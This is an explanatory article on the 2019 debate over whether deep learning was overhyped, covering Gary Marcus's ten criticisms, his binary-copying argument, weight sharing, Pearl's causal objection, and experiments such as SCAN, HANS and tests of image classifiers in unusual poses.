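# The 2019 dispute over deep learning hype and the future of AI progress

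## What was deep learning in 2019, and what was promised for it?

Deep learning is a way of building computer systems that learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. It uses neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple, connected numerical units loosely inspired by brain cells. By 2019 it was behind most well-known advances in artificial intelligence (AI), including speech recognition, machine translation and the tagging of faces in photographs. A group of critics argued that its promoters had oversold it and that it could not by itself reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks a person can. Some of them expected progress to stall soon. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was the most persistent of these critics. The researchers who had built the field answered in papers, in interviews and on Twitter.

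### How a neural network learns

In a review article for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) used the example of a program that sorts photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. The program takes in a photograph as a list of numbers that describe its pixels and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes on the total after a simple adjustment (in those years, usually turning negative totals into zero). The last layer gives four scores, one for each category. Training changes only the weights, which LeCun and colleagues compared to knobs. A typical system of the time might have hundreds of millions of them.

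Before training, the scores are worthless. The engineers feed in photographs with known labels, and a formula measures the *error*, which is how far the scores are from the ones they wanted. For each weight, the training program calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up a little. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The program repeats this with successive small batches of photographs until the error stops falling.

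A network with a single weight illustrates the arithmetic. Let the output be y = wx, let t be the correct answer, and let the error be E = ½(y − t)². The slope of the error with respect to the weight is then (y − t)x. With x = 2, t = 3 and a starting weight of 0.5, the output is 1, the error is 2 and the slope is −4, so the weight is too low. Subtracting one tenth of the slope raises it to 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the error drops to 0.72. Further corrections bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the error is zero.

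In a network of many layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. *Backpropagation* calculates each weight's effect by starting from the error at the output and working backwards, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus. Several groups discovered it independently in the 1970s and 1980s. Rumelhart et al., in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), observed that the units in the middle layers came to represent important features of the task, although nobody had specified them. In a network for images, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. Earlier methods had needed experts to design such features by hand. LeCun and colleagues expected deep learning to have many more successes because it needed so little of this work and could therefore easily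 use more data and faster computers.

Engineers test a finished network on examples it did not see in training. A good result shows that the network has done more than memorise. But the test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs. Much of the later argument was about generalisation outside the training data, which means giving right answers on cases that differ in kind from the training examples.

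### Symbols, networks and two winters

The older approach to AI was symbol manipulation, or computing with explicit symbols, variables and rules. For example, a programmer writes a rule that if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The computer can apply this rule to any three names, including new ones. It needs no examples, but somebody has to know the rule and state it. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) that a symbol has no meaningful internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols, whereas a neural network turns each word into a list of numbers. Tuesday and Thursday get similar lists, so whatever the network has learned about Tuesday carries over to Thursday almost automatically.

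Supporters of the two approaches, *symbolists* and *connectionists*, have been rivals for most of the history of AI. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights, led the *New York Times* to report that the US Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing the limits of perceptrons. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of a function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute, "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The perceptron outputs yes when the weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, exceeds a threshold θ. To compute "exclusive or", it must output no when both inputs are off, so θ is at least zero, and yes when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ each exceed θ.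 Because θ is at least zero, w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, and the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

Adding another layer removes the obstacle, but few researchers understood how to train one until the mid-1980s. In the meantime, the symbolic camp "mocked and ostracized" the connectionists, according to *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018). Both sides of the 2019 dispute could have found encouragement in the episode, because the proof was correct but applied to only one kind of network.

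The whole field of AI went through two *AI winters*, periods of sharply reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, dates the first from the early 1970s, when reports for the British government and the US Department of Defense were very pessimistic about the field's prospects and funding fell drastically in both countries. The second began in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. These systems failed in situations that the rules did not cover, because the specialists had been relying on common sense that nobody had written down. Cheap personal computers also destroyed the market for the specialised machines on which much symbolic AI ran, according to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*. Mitchell, who finished her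 doctorate in 1990, remembers being advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

The usual explanation for the winters is that researchers and companies promised too much. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) adds that the leading methods of each period also faced limits that mathematics can identify, though it treats those limits as necessary but not sufficient for the disappointments. If that is right, critics who feared a third winter had to show both that expectations were too high and that the method was close to some limit.

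### The rise after 2012

Deep learning gained wide attention in 2012 through a contest to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. A deep network trained on about a million images almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods. Researchers in computer vision, who had largely ignored neural networks, soon gave up their hand-designed features, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other large companies started their own deep learning projects. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat a world champion at the board game Go. From 2018 language models drew similar attention. These systems can learn from ordinary writing, without human labels, by predicting the next piece of a text or, in the case of Google's BERT, words missing from it. OpenAI's GPT-2 followed in February 2019.

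On 27 March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave its Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. ACM (2019) credited them with breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". ACM also called their method "the dominant paradigm in the field", in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *‘Nobel prize of computing’ reveals three winning fathers of AI revolution*.

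In Bloomberg's *Three 'Godfathers of Deep Learning' Selected for Turing Award*, Hinton recalled that when he worked on backpropagation in the 1980s, he expected practical uses almost at once, but they took nearly a quarter of a century. "We had no way of estimating how much data you would need," he said, and researchers couldn't estimate the computation either. His error is worth remembering when judging either camp's forecasts, because he was right about the method and still misjudged how long it would take.

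### What people promised

AI researchers have made sweeping predictions since the field began. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Mitchell quotes this alongside newer statements. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted, "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in 2015 that one of the company's goals for the next five to ten years was to "basically get better than human level at all of the primary human senses", among which he included "general cognition". Because Zuckerberg was stating a goal rather than making a forecast, missing it would be a lesser fault than Legg's prediction proving false.

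Marcus and Mitchell both singled out a more modest-looking promise, a rule of thumb that Andrew Ng offered executives in the *Harvard Business Review*. Ng had led the founding of the Google Brain research team and then ran AI at the Chinese company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) wrote that AI could probably automate, "either now or in the near future", any mental task that takes a typical person under a second. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

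Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, replied that people do many things in a second that machines at the time could not, such as reliably making sense of a scene or a sentence. Image systems had mistaken a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, an error no healthy person would make. Mitchell objects more fundamentally that the things people do without effort are often the hardest to automate, because evolution has had so long to perfect them. The speed of a human judgement is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it is for a machine.

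These are good objections to the rule, but they make Ng sound less cautious than he was. In the same article, he complained that the media painted "an unrealistic picture" of AI and called the systems of the time "extremely limited". He warned that they needed huge amounts of data, and he saw "no clear path yet" to higher levels of intelligence. Lynch (2017) quotes him saying similar things a few months later. The rule is also hard to prove wrong, since it includes the word "probably" and gives no date for "the near future".

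### Three claims that people ran together

A reader could conclude from Ng's article that AI was overhyped, or that it was about to automate a great deal of human work. Much of the 2019 dispute is similarly ambiguous, because "deep learning is overhyped" can mean at least three things.

- The *insufficiency claim* says that deep learning alone cannot produce general intelligence. It carries no date, and rapid progress on particular tasks does not refute it.
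- The *slowdown claim* says that progress from deep learning was about to slow or stop. This is a forecast, and a few years are enough to test it.
- The *exaggeration claim* says that companies, researchers or the press overstated what systems could do. The test is to compare what they said with what the systems did at the time.

None of these implies another. A method can improve for decades and still fall short of general intelligence. It can also stall for lack of data and computing power and then recover, as neural networks did between the 1980s and 2012. And a newspaper can exaggerate what a system can do, even if later systems match the description.

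Marcus made all three claims, with differing confidence. He was firm that deep learning was insufficient. After listing ten weaknesses, he concluded that other techniques must supplement it to reach AGI. He was less certain about a slowdown, writing that the method "may well be approaching a wall". He also warned that hype could bring on another AI winter. He wanted researchers to keep using deep learning as one tool among several, and he became the chief advocate of *hybrid systems*, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. François Chollet, a Google engineer and the author of the Keras software for neural networks, made a narrower claim about a slowdown. Marcus quotes him as saying in December 2017 that vision and speech, where deep learning had made the most progress, had entered "diminishing returns territory".

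Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher with a blog, went much further. Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, compared the collapse he expected to a stock market crash, saying that nobody could tell exactly when it would happen but that it was almost certain to come, "perhaps sooner rather than later". The May 2018 post mixes the claims together. Piekniewski argues for a slowdown by reading a chart of computing power as evidence that bigger networks no longer brought worthwhile gains. He also mocks the field's stars as "cheap celebrities" and says that "a different paradigm is needed". Some of his evidence is thin, such as a count of how often Ng tweeted. His follow-up, *AI winter* (2018), reports that the post drew nearly a quarter of a million views within six months. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also expected the cycle of springs and winters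 to continue, but she put more weight on exaggeration and treated the question of whether more layers and more data would be enough as open.

Piekniewski cited LeCun and Hinton in support of his view, since LeCun had warned of overexcitement and Hinton had voiced doubts about current methods. The prizewinners did acknowledge limits in those methods. LeCun, a professor at New York University and Facebook's chief AI scientist, had concluded in the 2015 review with Bengio and Hinton that major progress would require combining learned representations with complex reasoning. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, said at a research conference in December 2019 that existing machines "learn in a very narrow way" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2019, from a report in *Wired*). In their joint 2021 lecture, all three wrote of "fundamental deficiencies" that scaling alone could not overcome.

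None of this made them allies of Marcus, because the claim that deep learning alone is insufficient leaves open what is missing, and they disagreed with him about that. Marcus thought that networks needed symbol manipulation beside them. Bengio told Bloomberg that general intelligence would need new architectures, but he meant deep learning architectures. Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, expected very large neural networks to produce rational thought by themselves. He likened combining networks with symbol manipulation to building an electric motor and using it only to run the fuel injectors of a petrol engine.

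## What did sceptics say deep learning could not do?

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which Marcus published on 2 January 2018, lists ten weaknesses of the technique. People kept returning to the paper in later disputes about deep learning's weaknesses. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so the list mostly describes the field at the end of 2017. Marcus also made the broader claim that deep learning is insufficient, relying on an argument he had been making for twenty years about networks that copy binary numbers.

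### Ten limits and their common source

Marcus first objected to how much data deep learning needs. People can learn a concept from one definition. In his example, someone told that a "schmister" is a sister older than 10 and younger than 21 can immediately say whether they have one. Neural networks at the time could not learn from verbal definitions, and they worked best with thousands to billions of examples. They were also bad at applying what they had learned to new situations. A DeepMind program for Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall, seemed to have learned to tunnel through the wall, but a more advanced program failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.

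Three of the limits concern structure and knowledge. Sentences have parts inside parts, but most language models of the time treated a sentence as a string of words. Marcus thought this would also limit inference, because a system that cannot tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving whom. Many inferences also need background knowledge, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. No text states the answer, and Marcus knew of nobody who had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Researchers usually gave a network its training data and little else. One project had a network learn from raw pixels how towers of blocks fall, although it could have been given Newton's laws.

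Marcus also complained that networks learn correlations without representing causes, and that they depend on the world staying stable. To support the second complaint, he cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. The example is odd because Google Flu Trends was a simple statistical model, not a neural network.

The remaining limits are about trust. Nobody can read a network's millions of weights the way they can read a program. Image systems had mistaken yellow and black stripes for a school bus, and a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator. Engineers could get a network to work in one set of circumstances but could not guarantee that it would work in the next.

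The ten weaknesses are connected. Marcus presents unreliable answers as partly a result of the other weaknesses, and the difficulty of engineering as a result of all of them. He traces data hunger, weak transfer, poor inference and the ease of fooling a network to a single "fundamental problem", generalisation outside the training data. The assumption of a stable world is part of the same problem, since change brings cases unlike the old ones. Opacity is a separate problem, because a network could generalise perfectly and still be impossible to interpret. At least half of the list therefore depends on generalisation, about which Marcus had a precise argument.

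### The network that could not copy an odd number

In *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), Marcus gives four examples of a task. The input 1010 goes with the output 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. When he asked people what goes with 1111, they said 1111, but his network usually output 1110.

Marcus's original experiment, reported in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), used ten-digit binary numbers. A network with ten inputs, ten outputs and ten units between them easily learned to copy all 1,024 numbers when he trained it on all of them. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it never learned to copy odd ones. Adding units or layers did not help, nor did changing the learning rate or the order of the examples.

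The reason lies in the rule for changing weights, which Marcus gives in *Multilayer Perceptrons* (2003), another chapter of the book:

Δw = η(t − y)a

This is the correction from the earlier single-weight example, where t was the correct output and y the actual one. Δw is the change in the weight, a is the input value at the other end of the connection, and η sets the step size (one tenth in that example).

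The fourth input is 0 in every training example, so the change to the weight from the fourth input to the fourth output is η(t − y) × 0 = 0, however large the error. The weight keeps its random starting value, say 0.03. Adding layers doesn't change this, because for a weight that leads into a middle layer, backpropagation replaces (t − y) with an estimate of how much the middle unit contributed to the error but still multiplies the result by a.

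The frozen weight is only part of the reason the network fails. The fourth output's correct answer is also 0 in every example, so training adjusts its other incoming weights until the first three digits have no combined effect on it. In the simplest version of the network, with no middle layer, the input 1111 therefore sends the fourth output 0 from the first three digits and 0.03 from the last, so its answer is very close to 0. The other three outputs have learned to copy, but this doesn't help the fourth, because the formula for adjusting a weight into the fourth output uses only that output's error. Marcus calls this *training independence*.

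Practice on a different task did not help either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits, odd numbers included, and then taught it to reverse strings (11001 becomes 10011) using only even numbers. The network could not reverse odd numbers, even though its last input had received plenty of 1s during the copying task.

Marcus thought neural networks had trouble applying general rules to items that were not in their training data. He trained a language network that had one unit for each word on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". When given "a blicket is a", people add "blicket", but the network did not. Similarly, someone who learns that Abel is Cain's sibling knows that Cain is Abel's, but a well-known network for family relationships could not draw that conclusion about people who were not in its training data. Marcus and his colleagues had also played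 seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". When the infants then heard new syllables, they looked longer towards sequences that broke the pattern, which suggests that they had learned something more abstract than the sounds.

Marcus added that the network's answer, 1110, is logically legitimate, because no training example had a 1 in the last place. People, however, give a different answer. His evidence for how people answer this puzzle was informal, though few would doubt it.

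People get their answer by assuming that the four places in each row of digits are the same sort of thing, and that the last place on the left matches the last on the right. A plain network has nothing built in that corresponds to this assumption. If an engineer scrambled the order of the inputs, always in the same way, the network would learn just as well, because no part of its wiring pairs the fourth input with the fourth output. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) argues that people find the task easy because the identity between input and output stands out to them, and that many tasks have no such match. A network that names handwritten digits, for instance, turns a grid of pixels into one of ten categories, so it cannot produce its answer by copying the input.

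### Sharing the weights

The standard reply to Marcus is to build that assumption into the network. If all four positions share one weight, each output is y = wa, and every position contributes to the weight's correction. Suppose w starts at 0.2, the learning rate η is 0.1 and the training example is 1110. The first three positions each have an error of 0.8 and the last contributes nothing, so w rises by 0.1 × 2.4 to 0.44. Further examples bring it to 1. The network then copies 1111 correctly, even though the last position never received a 1 in training, because that position uses the same weight as the others.

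Convolution, the technique for which LeCun was best known, was not new in 2018. It shares weights across an image so that a network can recognise a circle on the right after seeing circles only on the left. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) reran Marcus's test with the numbers from 0 to 31. A plain network with one layer of weights again failed to copy the odd numbers, but a convolutional network succeeded, and the same solution works for inputs of any length.

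Marcus accepted that convolution solves this class of problem but denied that the solution is general. A plain convolution treats every position alike, so it can move each digit the same distance, but his reversal task requires moving each digit a different distance. The engineer must therefore know what kind of weight sharing suits the task. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion: whether a learning algorithm extends rules of sameness to symbols outside its training data depends on how the designer encodes the inputs and on the training procedure.

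Ordinary networks still had the same basic problem when Marcus wrote his appraisal. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) tested networks on the simple task of reproducing a number. The researchers trained them on numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them on numbers between −20 and 20. Errors grew steeply outside the training range for every design whose units did more than add and multiply, even though many could in theory have represented the correct function. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus repeated his argument but applied it to networks "of certain sorts", giving fully connected networks as his example.

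Other designs can extrapolate a long way. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes machines with a spatial memory that learn to add binary numbers. Machines trained on inputs of up to ten symbols added correctly at those lengths but scored only 72 to 83% on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. Machines trained on inputs of up to twenty symbols made almost no errors, even when adding two 100-digit numbers. A longer input is less novel than a digit that never appeared in training, but the machines still learned from examples to generalise well outside their training data.

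Marcus had a second answer to weight sharing, and the rest of the dispute depends on it. In 1998 some critics proposed a tiny network with one input and one output, which a control device would slide along the string one digit at a time. Marcus agreed that this would work, because he said it was the ordinary computer program "for each digit, copy the digit", built out of different parts. In his terms, such a network *implements* symbol manipulation, and he was arguing against researchers who hoped to *eliminate* symbols from the explanation of the mind.

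This defence limits what Marcus's argument can show. If every network that succeeds counts as symbol manipulation, no network's success can refute him, but his argument then shows only that engineers need the right kind of network, not that they need anything besides networks. Marcus came close to saying so in the book, where he rejected the simple claim that multilayer networks cannot represent rules and said that the question was which designs do.

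### Variables, binding and hybrid systems

Marcus wanted machines to have the variables, bindings and operations found in algebra. In x = y + 2, the letters are *variables*, which can hold any number. Giving y the value 5 is *binding*, and adding 2 is an *operation*. The operation works equally well on a number nobody has used before, because it applies to whatever the variable holds. A computer copies a number in the same way. It has one set of memory cells for x and another for y, and it copies each cell of one into the matching cell of the other, regardless of what the cells held before.

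Marcus set five requirements for a system that could do this. It must keep variables distinct from their values, represent relations between variables, bind values to variables, apply its operations to any value, and learn the relations from examples. A conventional program easily meets the first four, but a person usually has to write the rule, while a plain network learns from examples but falls short on the others. Hybrid systems are attractive because they could combine the strengths of both.

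Marcus and his teacher, the psychologist Steven Pinker, had proposed a two-part model for the past tense of English verbs. An associative network handles irregular verbs such as "sing", which fall into clusters of similar verbs, and a rule adds "-ed" to everything else. The network explains why people are willing to turn the invented verb "spling" into "splang", and the rule explains why they readily say that Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev, even though that verb sounds like no other.

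By 2018 Gary Marcus was proposing that AI as a whole use deep learning for perception and symbols for abstract reasoning. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he wrote that nobody would build a web browser by training a network on records of keystrokes and screens, and that deep learning had no obvious way to take in a plain fact like "dogs have noses" and combine it with others. *Rebooting AI*, which he published in 2019 with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, presented the case to general readers and called for machines that start with common-sense knowledge of time, space and causality.

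The evidence that hybrids would work was thin. Marcus cited work by two DeepMind researchers, Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette, on the children's counting game Fizz-Buzz, in which players replace multiples of certain numbers with words. An ordinary network could not learn the rules, while a system that combined backpropagation with variables and operations did far better. But a game with short, exact rules is especially well suited to symbolic methods. Marcus conceded that symbolic systems had often proved brittle on their own and that no hybrid had yet scaled up to anything like general intelligence. He blamed some of the brittleness on the small computers and scarce data of earlier decades. That is fair, though supporters of neural networks had said the same about their own failures before 2012.

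### Pearl on causes

Judea Pearl, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a different objection. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Pearl held that a "model-blind" learner, one with no model of what causes what, could never reach human-level AI. He made this argument at NIPS, the leading conference on neural networks, in December 2017. Even a curve that fits the data well shows only which things tend to occur together, not what would happen if you changed one of them.

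Marcus's example of children's height and vocabulary can illustrate the difference between correlation and causation. Suppose that half of 1,000 children are tall, and that 400 of the 500 tall children know a certain list of words, compared with 100 of the 500 short ones. Height might produce vocabulary, or the tall children might be older, with age producing both. The two explanations fit the figures equally well, so a network that predicts vocabulary from height will learn the same relationship either way. But a drug that made every child tall would raise the number who know the words from 500 to 800 if height produces vocabulary, and leave it at 500 if age does.

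Pearl's notation separates the two questions. P(words | tall) is the chance that a child who happens to be tall knows the words, and it is 0.8. P(words | do(tall)) is the chance after somebody has *made* the child tall, and it could be 0.8 or 0.5. Data on another million children would not show which. Recording their ages would help, but only somebody who already suspected that age was a cause would know to do so.

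Pearl's argument is stronger than Marcus's because it is mathematical, and no change to a network's design can avoid it. It is also less specific to deep learning, since a symbolic program with the same table of heights and vocabularies would have the same problem. The argument limits learning from passive observation without causal assumptions. Programs that play games don't learn that way, because they act and see the results. Neither do programs that learn from books, which are full of reports of what happened when people tried things.

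### What the researchers replied

Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, answered Marcus within a day or so in a series of at least ten tweets. According to Synced, he called the appraisal a "disappointing article". He objected that networks learn representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. A translation network reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and then produces a new sentence, and it worked better than anything symbolic AI had achieved. Dietterich described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts, such as convolution, researchers were still discovering. Translation is a good example because symbols were supposed to be indispensable for language. But a method can beat the older ones and still fall short of general intelligence, so the example does not refute the claim that deep learning is insufficient for it.

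LeCun agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers. This was not quite fair, because Marcus had discussed learning without labels, including LeCun's idea of having a network predict the next frame of a video. Marcus had concluded that it offered no advance towards open-ended inference. That conclusion now looks wrong, since language models that learned mainly by predicting unlabelled text went on to answer questions like the one about polyester salad.

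In another exchange late in 2018, Dietterich argued that deep learning had no known limits and was still changing. Marcus granted that this was "technically correct", since nobody had formally proved a limit on deep learning as a whole. He replied that there was still plenty of suggestive evidence of limits in networks' poor reasoning, their weak comprehension of language and how easily they could be fooled. Both men had a point. Training independence is a provable limit on fully connected networks, which an engineer can escape by changing the design. But if "deep learning" covers every design that researchers may yet think of, no experiment could count against it, and the lack of a proof is weak evidence about whether the method will succeed.

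Some of the limits on the list are much more fundamental than others. Networks of the time could not learn a word from its definition, but in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after reading one definition of it. GPT-3 had first been trained on hundreds of billions of words, so the need for data had moved to an earlier stage rather than disappeared. The complaint about sentence structure was weaker from the start. Marcus inferred that a network without explicit sentence trees would have to rely on poor substitutes, but he accepts in his own book that a network can carry out a rule without representing it explicitly.

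Deep learning's opacity is inherent in the method, because training sets the weights and nobody assigns them a meaning. The problem of trust is only partly inherent. Any system that learns from examples can fail on cases unlike those examples, and better networks can make such errors rarer without giving engineers the guarantee that Marcus said they lacked.

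## Did experiments of the time support the sceptics?

Marcus had demonstrated the problem of generalisation mostly on small networks of his own, some of them twenty years old. Between 2017 and 2019, other researchers ran comparable tests on the kinds of network that laboratories and companies were using. Many of these networks failed in roughly the way he would have predicted, though several of the experiments also produced encouraging results for deep learning. Others had begun to ask whether newly published neural methods beat older ones, and they found that in two fields many did not.

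### New combinations of familiar words

Someone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can understand "jump twice" without having heard it before. This is an example of compositionality, in which the meaning of a whole follows from its parts and how they are combined. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake of New York University and Baroni of Facebook tested networks for compositionality using SCAN, a miniature language of 13 words.

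The 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with only one correct sequence of actions. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the type of network that then dominated machine translation. Each network condensed a command into a list of numbers before turning it into actions.

When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, the networks did very well. After training on 80% of the commands, the best version got 99.8% of the others right. Another version got about 93% right after training on only 4%. But Lake and Baroni then left out commands systematically, training the networks on "walk", "run" and "look" both alone and in combinations, but on "jump" only by itself.

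| When the network saw it | Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | run | RUN |
| Training | run twice | RUN RUN |
| Training | jump | JUMP |
| Test only | jump twice | JUMP JUMP |

A program with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x again" would get "jump twice" right by replacing x with "jump". The best network got 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words right.

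Lake and Baroni examined one of the networks to see why. They compared the lists of numbers it used to represent different commands, using a measure on which identical lists score 1. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", so the network represented the three similarly. The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Because "jump" had never appeared in a combination, it lacked the kind of similarity that links Tuesday and Thursday, and nothing the network had learned about "run twice" carried over to it.

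The networks had also seen "turn left" only by itself, yet the best of them got 90.3% of the commands that combined it with others right. Turning left is part of the answer to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had practised combining that action with others. Even so, a typical network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left".

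The "jump" test is arguably unfair. A learner that has seen a word only in isolation has little reason to treat it like "walk", and Lake and Baroni accepted that the test might be too demanding for a network. So they added some commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training set. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the rest right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. These figures fit Marcus's complaint that deep learning needs too much data better than the idea that networks cannot combine words at all.

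The networks also struggled with longer sequences. Those trained on commands needing up to 22 actions scored at most 20.8% on commands needing 24 to 48. Part of the problem was that they stopped at the wrong point, because the best network reached 60.2% when the researchers gave it the correct length. The adding machines of 2026 described above show that systems that learn from examples do not have to fail in this way.

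In a small translation experiment, Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy" and its French translation to the training data 1,000 times. They then tested the network on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. GPT-3's success with invented words three years later suggests that this weakness did not last long.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that SCAN did not always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to measure. They proposed running the task backwards, from actions to commands, and found that models good at SCAN were not necessarily good at the reverse. Another follow-up, described in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), tested new combinations of familiar words instead of a word learned in isolation. The networks had been trained on "jump", "around" and "right",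 but not on "jump around right". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks, the type Lake and Baroni used, "utterly fail" at both this test and the original. Convolutional networks did better, as they had on Marcus's odd numbers, but *Compositionality decomposed* notes that their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

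### Shortcuts in language tests

Defenders of deep learning could reply that SCAN is an artificial language and that networks did well on real ones. By early 2019, Google's BERT was close to human scores on several tests of language understanding. Two studies that year examined how BERT got its answers.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined a task in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by understanding the sentences, or by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In the standard training collection of nearly 400,000 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs support this shortcut and only 261 contradict it. The shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies, so training puts little pressure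 on a network to learn a better method.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to find out whether networks were using such shortcuts. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs, and a shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them.

| Shortcut | First sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any sentence made of the same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
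| Accept any unbroken string of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

BERT and three older models had done well on the standard test. On HANS, they nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. They therefore scored almost perfectly when it did follow, but mostly scored under 10% when it did not, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got none of the simplest reversals right, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair. Three linguists averaged 97%.

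One of the older models, SPINN, received a diagram of each sentence's grammatical structure along with its words. It did better than the other two older models on the second and third shortcuts, which modestly supports Marcus's view that networks need explicit sentence structure. But BERT received no diagrams and beat SPINN on the first and third.

McCoy and colleagues put most of the blame on the training data. When they increased it by about 8%, adding 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS, nearly all the models did very well. They then left out some types of the added sentences to test whether the models had merely memorised the patterns. BERT handled some of the missing types well and scored zero on others. The models could evidently learn to avoid a shortcut, but engineers had to know about it first and supply counterexamples.

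Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT on a harder task in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. BERT received a claim, a reason for it and two possible linking assumptions, and had to choose the assumption that made the argument work. One example claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task.

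Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task seems to need knowledge of the world that nobody had given BERT. They found that when only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", it was the right one 61% of the time. Other common words gave similar clues. They then trained BERT on the assumptions alone. Without the claims and reasons, the task should have been impossible, but BERT still scored up to 71%.

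To fix this, they added a second version of every argument with the claim reversed. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other assumption becomes the right one, though neither assumption is reworded. A system that relies on "not" now gets one version right and the other wrong. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is a fair assessment of its 77% score, and it strongly supports the claim that people were exaggerating what such systems could do. It is weaker evidence about the limits of deep learning, because BERT had only 1,210 training arguments. Niven and Kao also found that BERT relied less on the most obvious clue than the simpler models did, because it could pick up subtler patterns. They took this as a sign that BERT was a very strong learner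 and as a reason to design tests more carefully.

### Strange poses and a second ImageNet test

Some of the image errors that Marcus cited involved objects that researchers had made to fool a network, such as a turtle that it classified as a rifle. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used ordinary objects and changed only their position. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found around traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, from many angles and distances. A well-known Google network correctly classified 83% of the images showing common poses, slightly above its usual score on ImageNet photographs. For random poses, its median accuracy per object was 3.09%.

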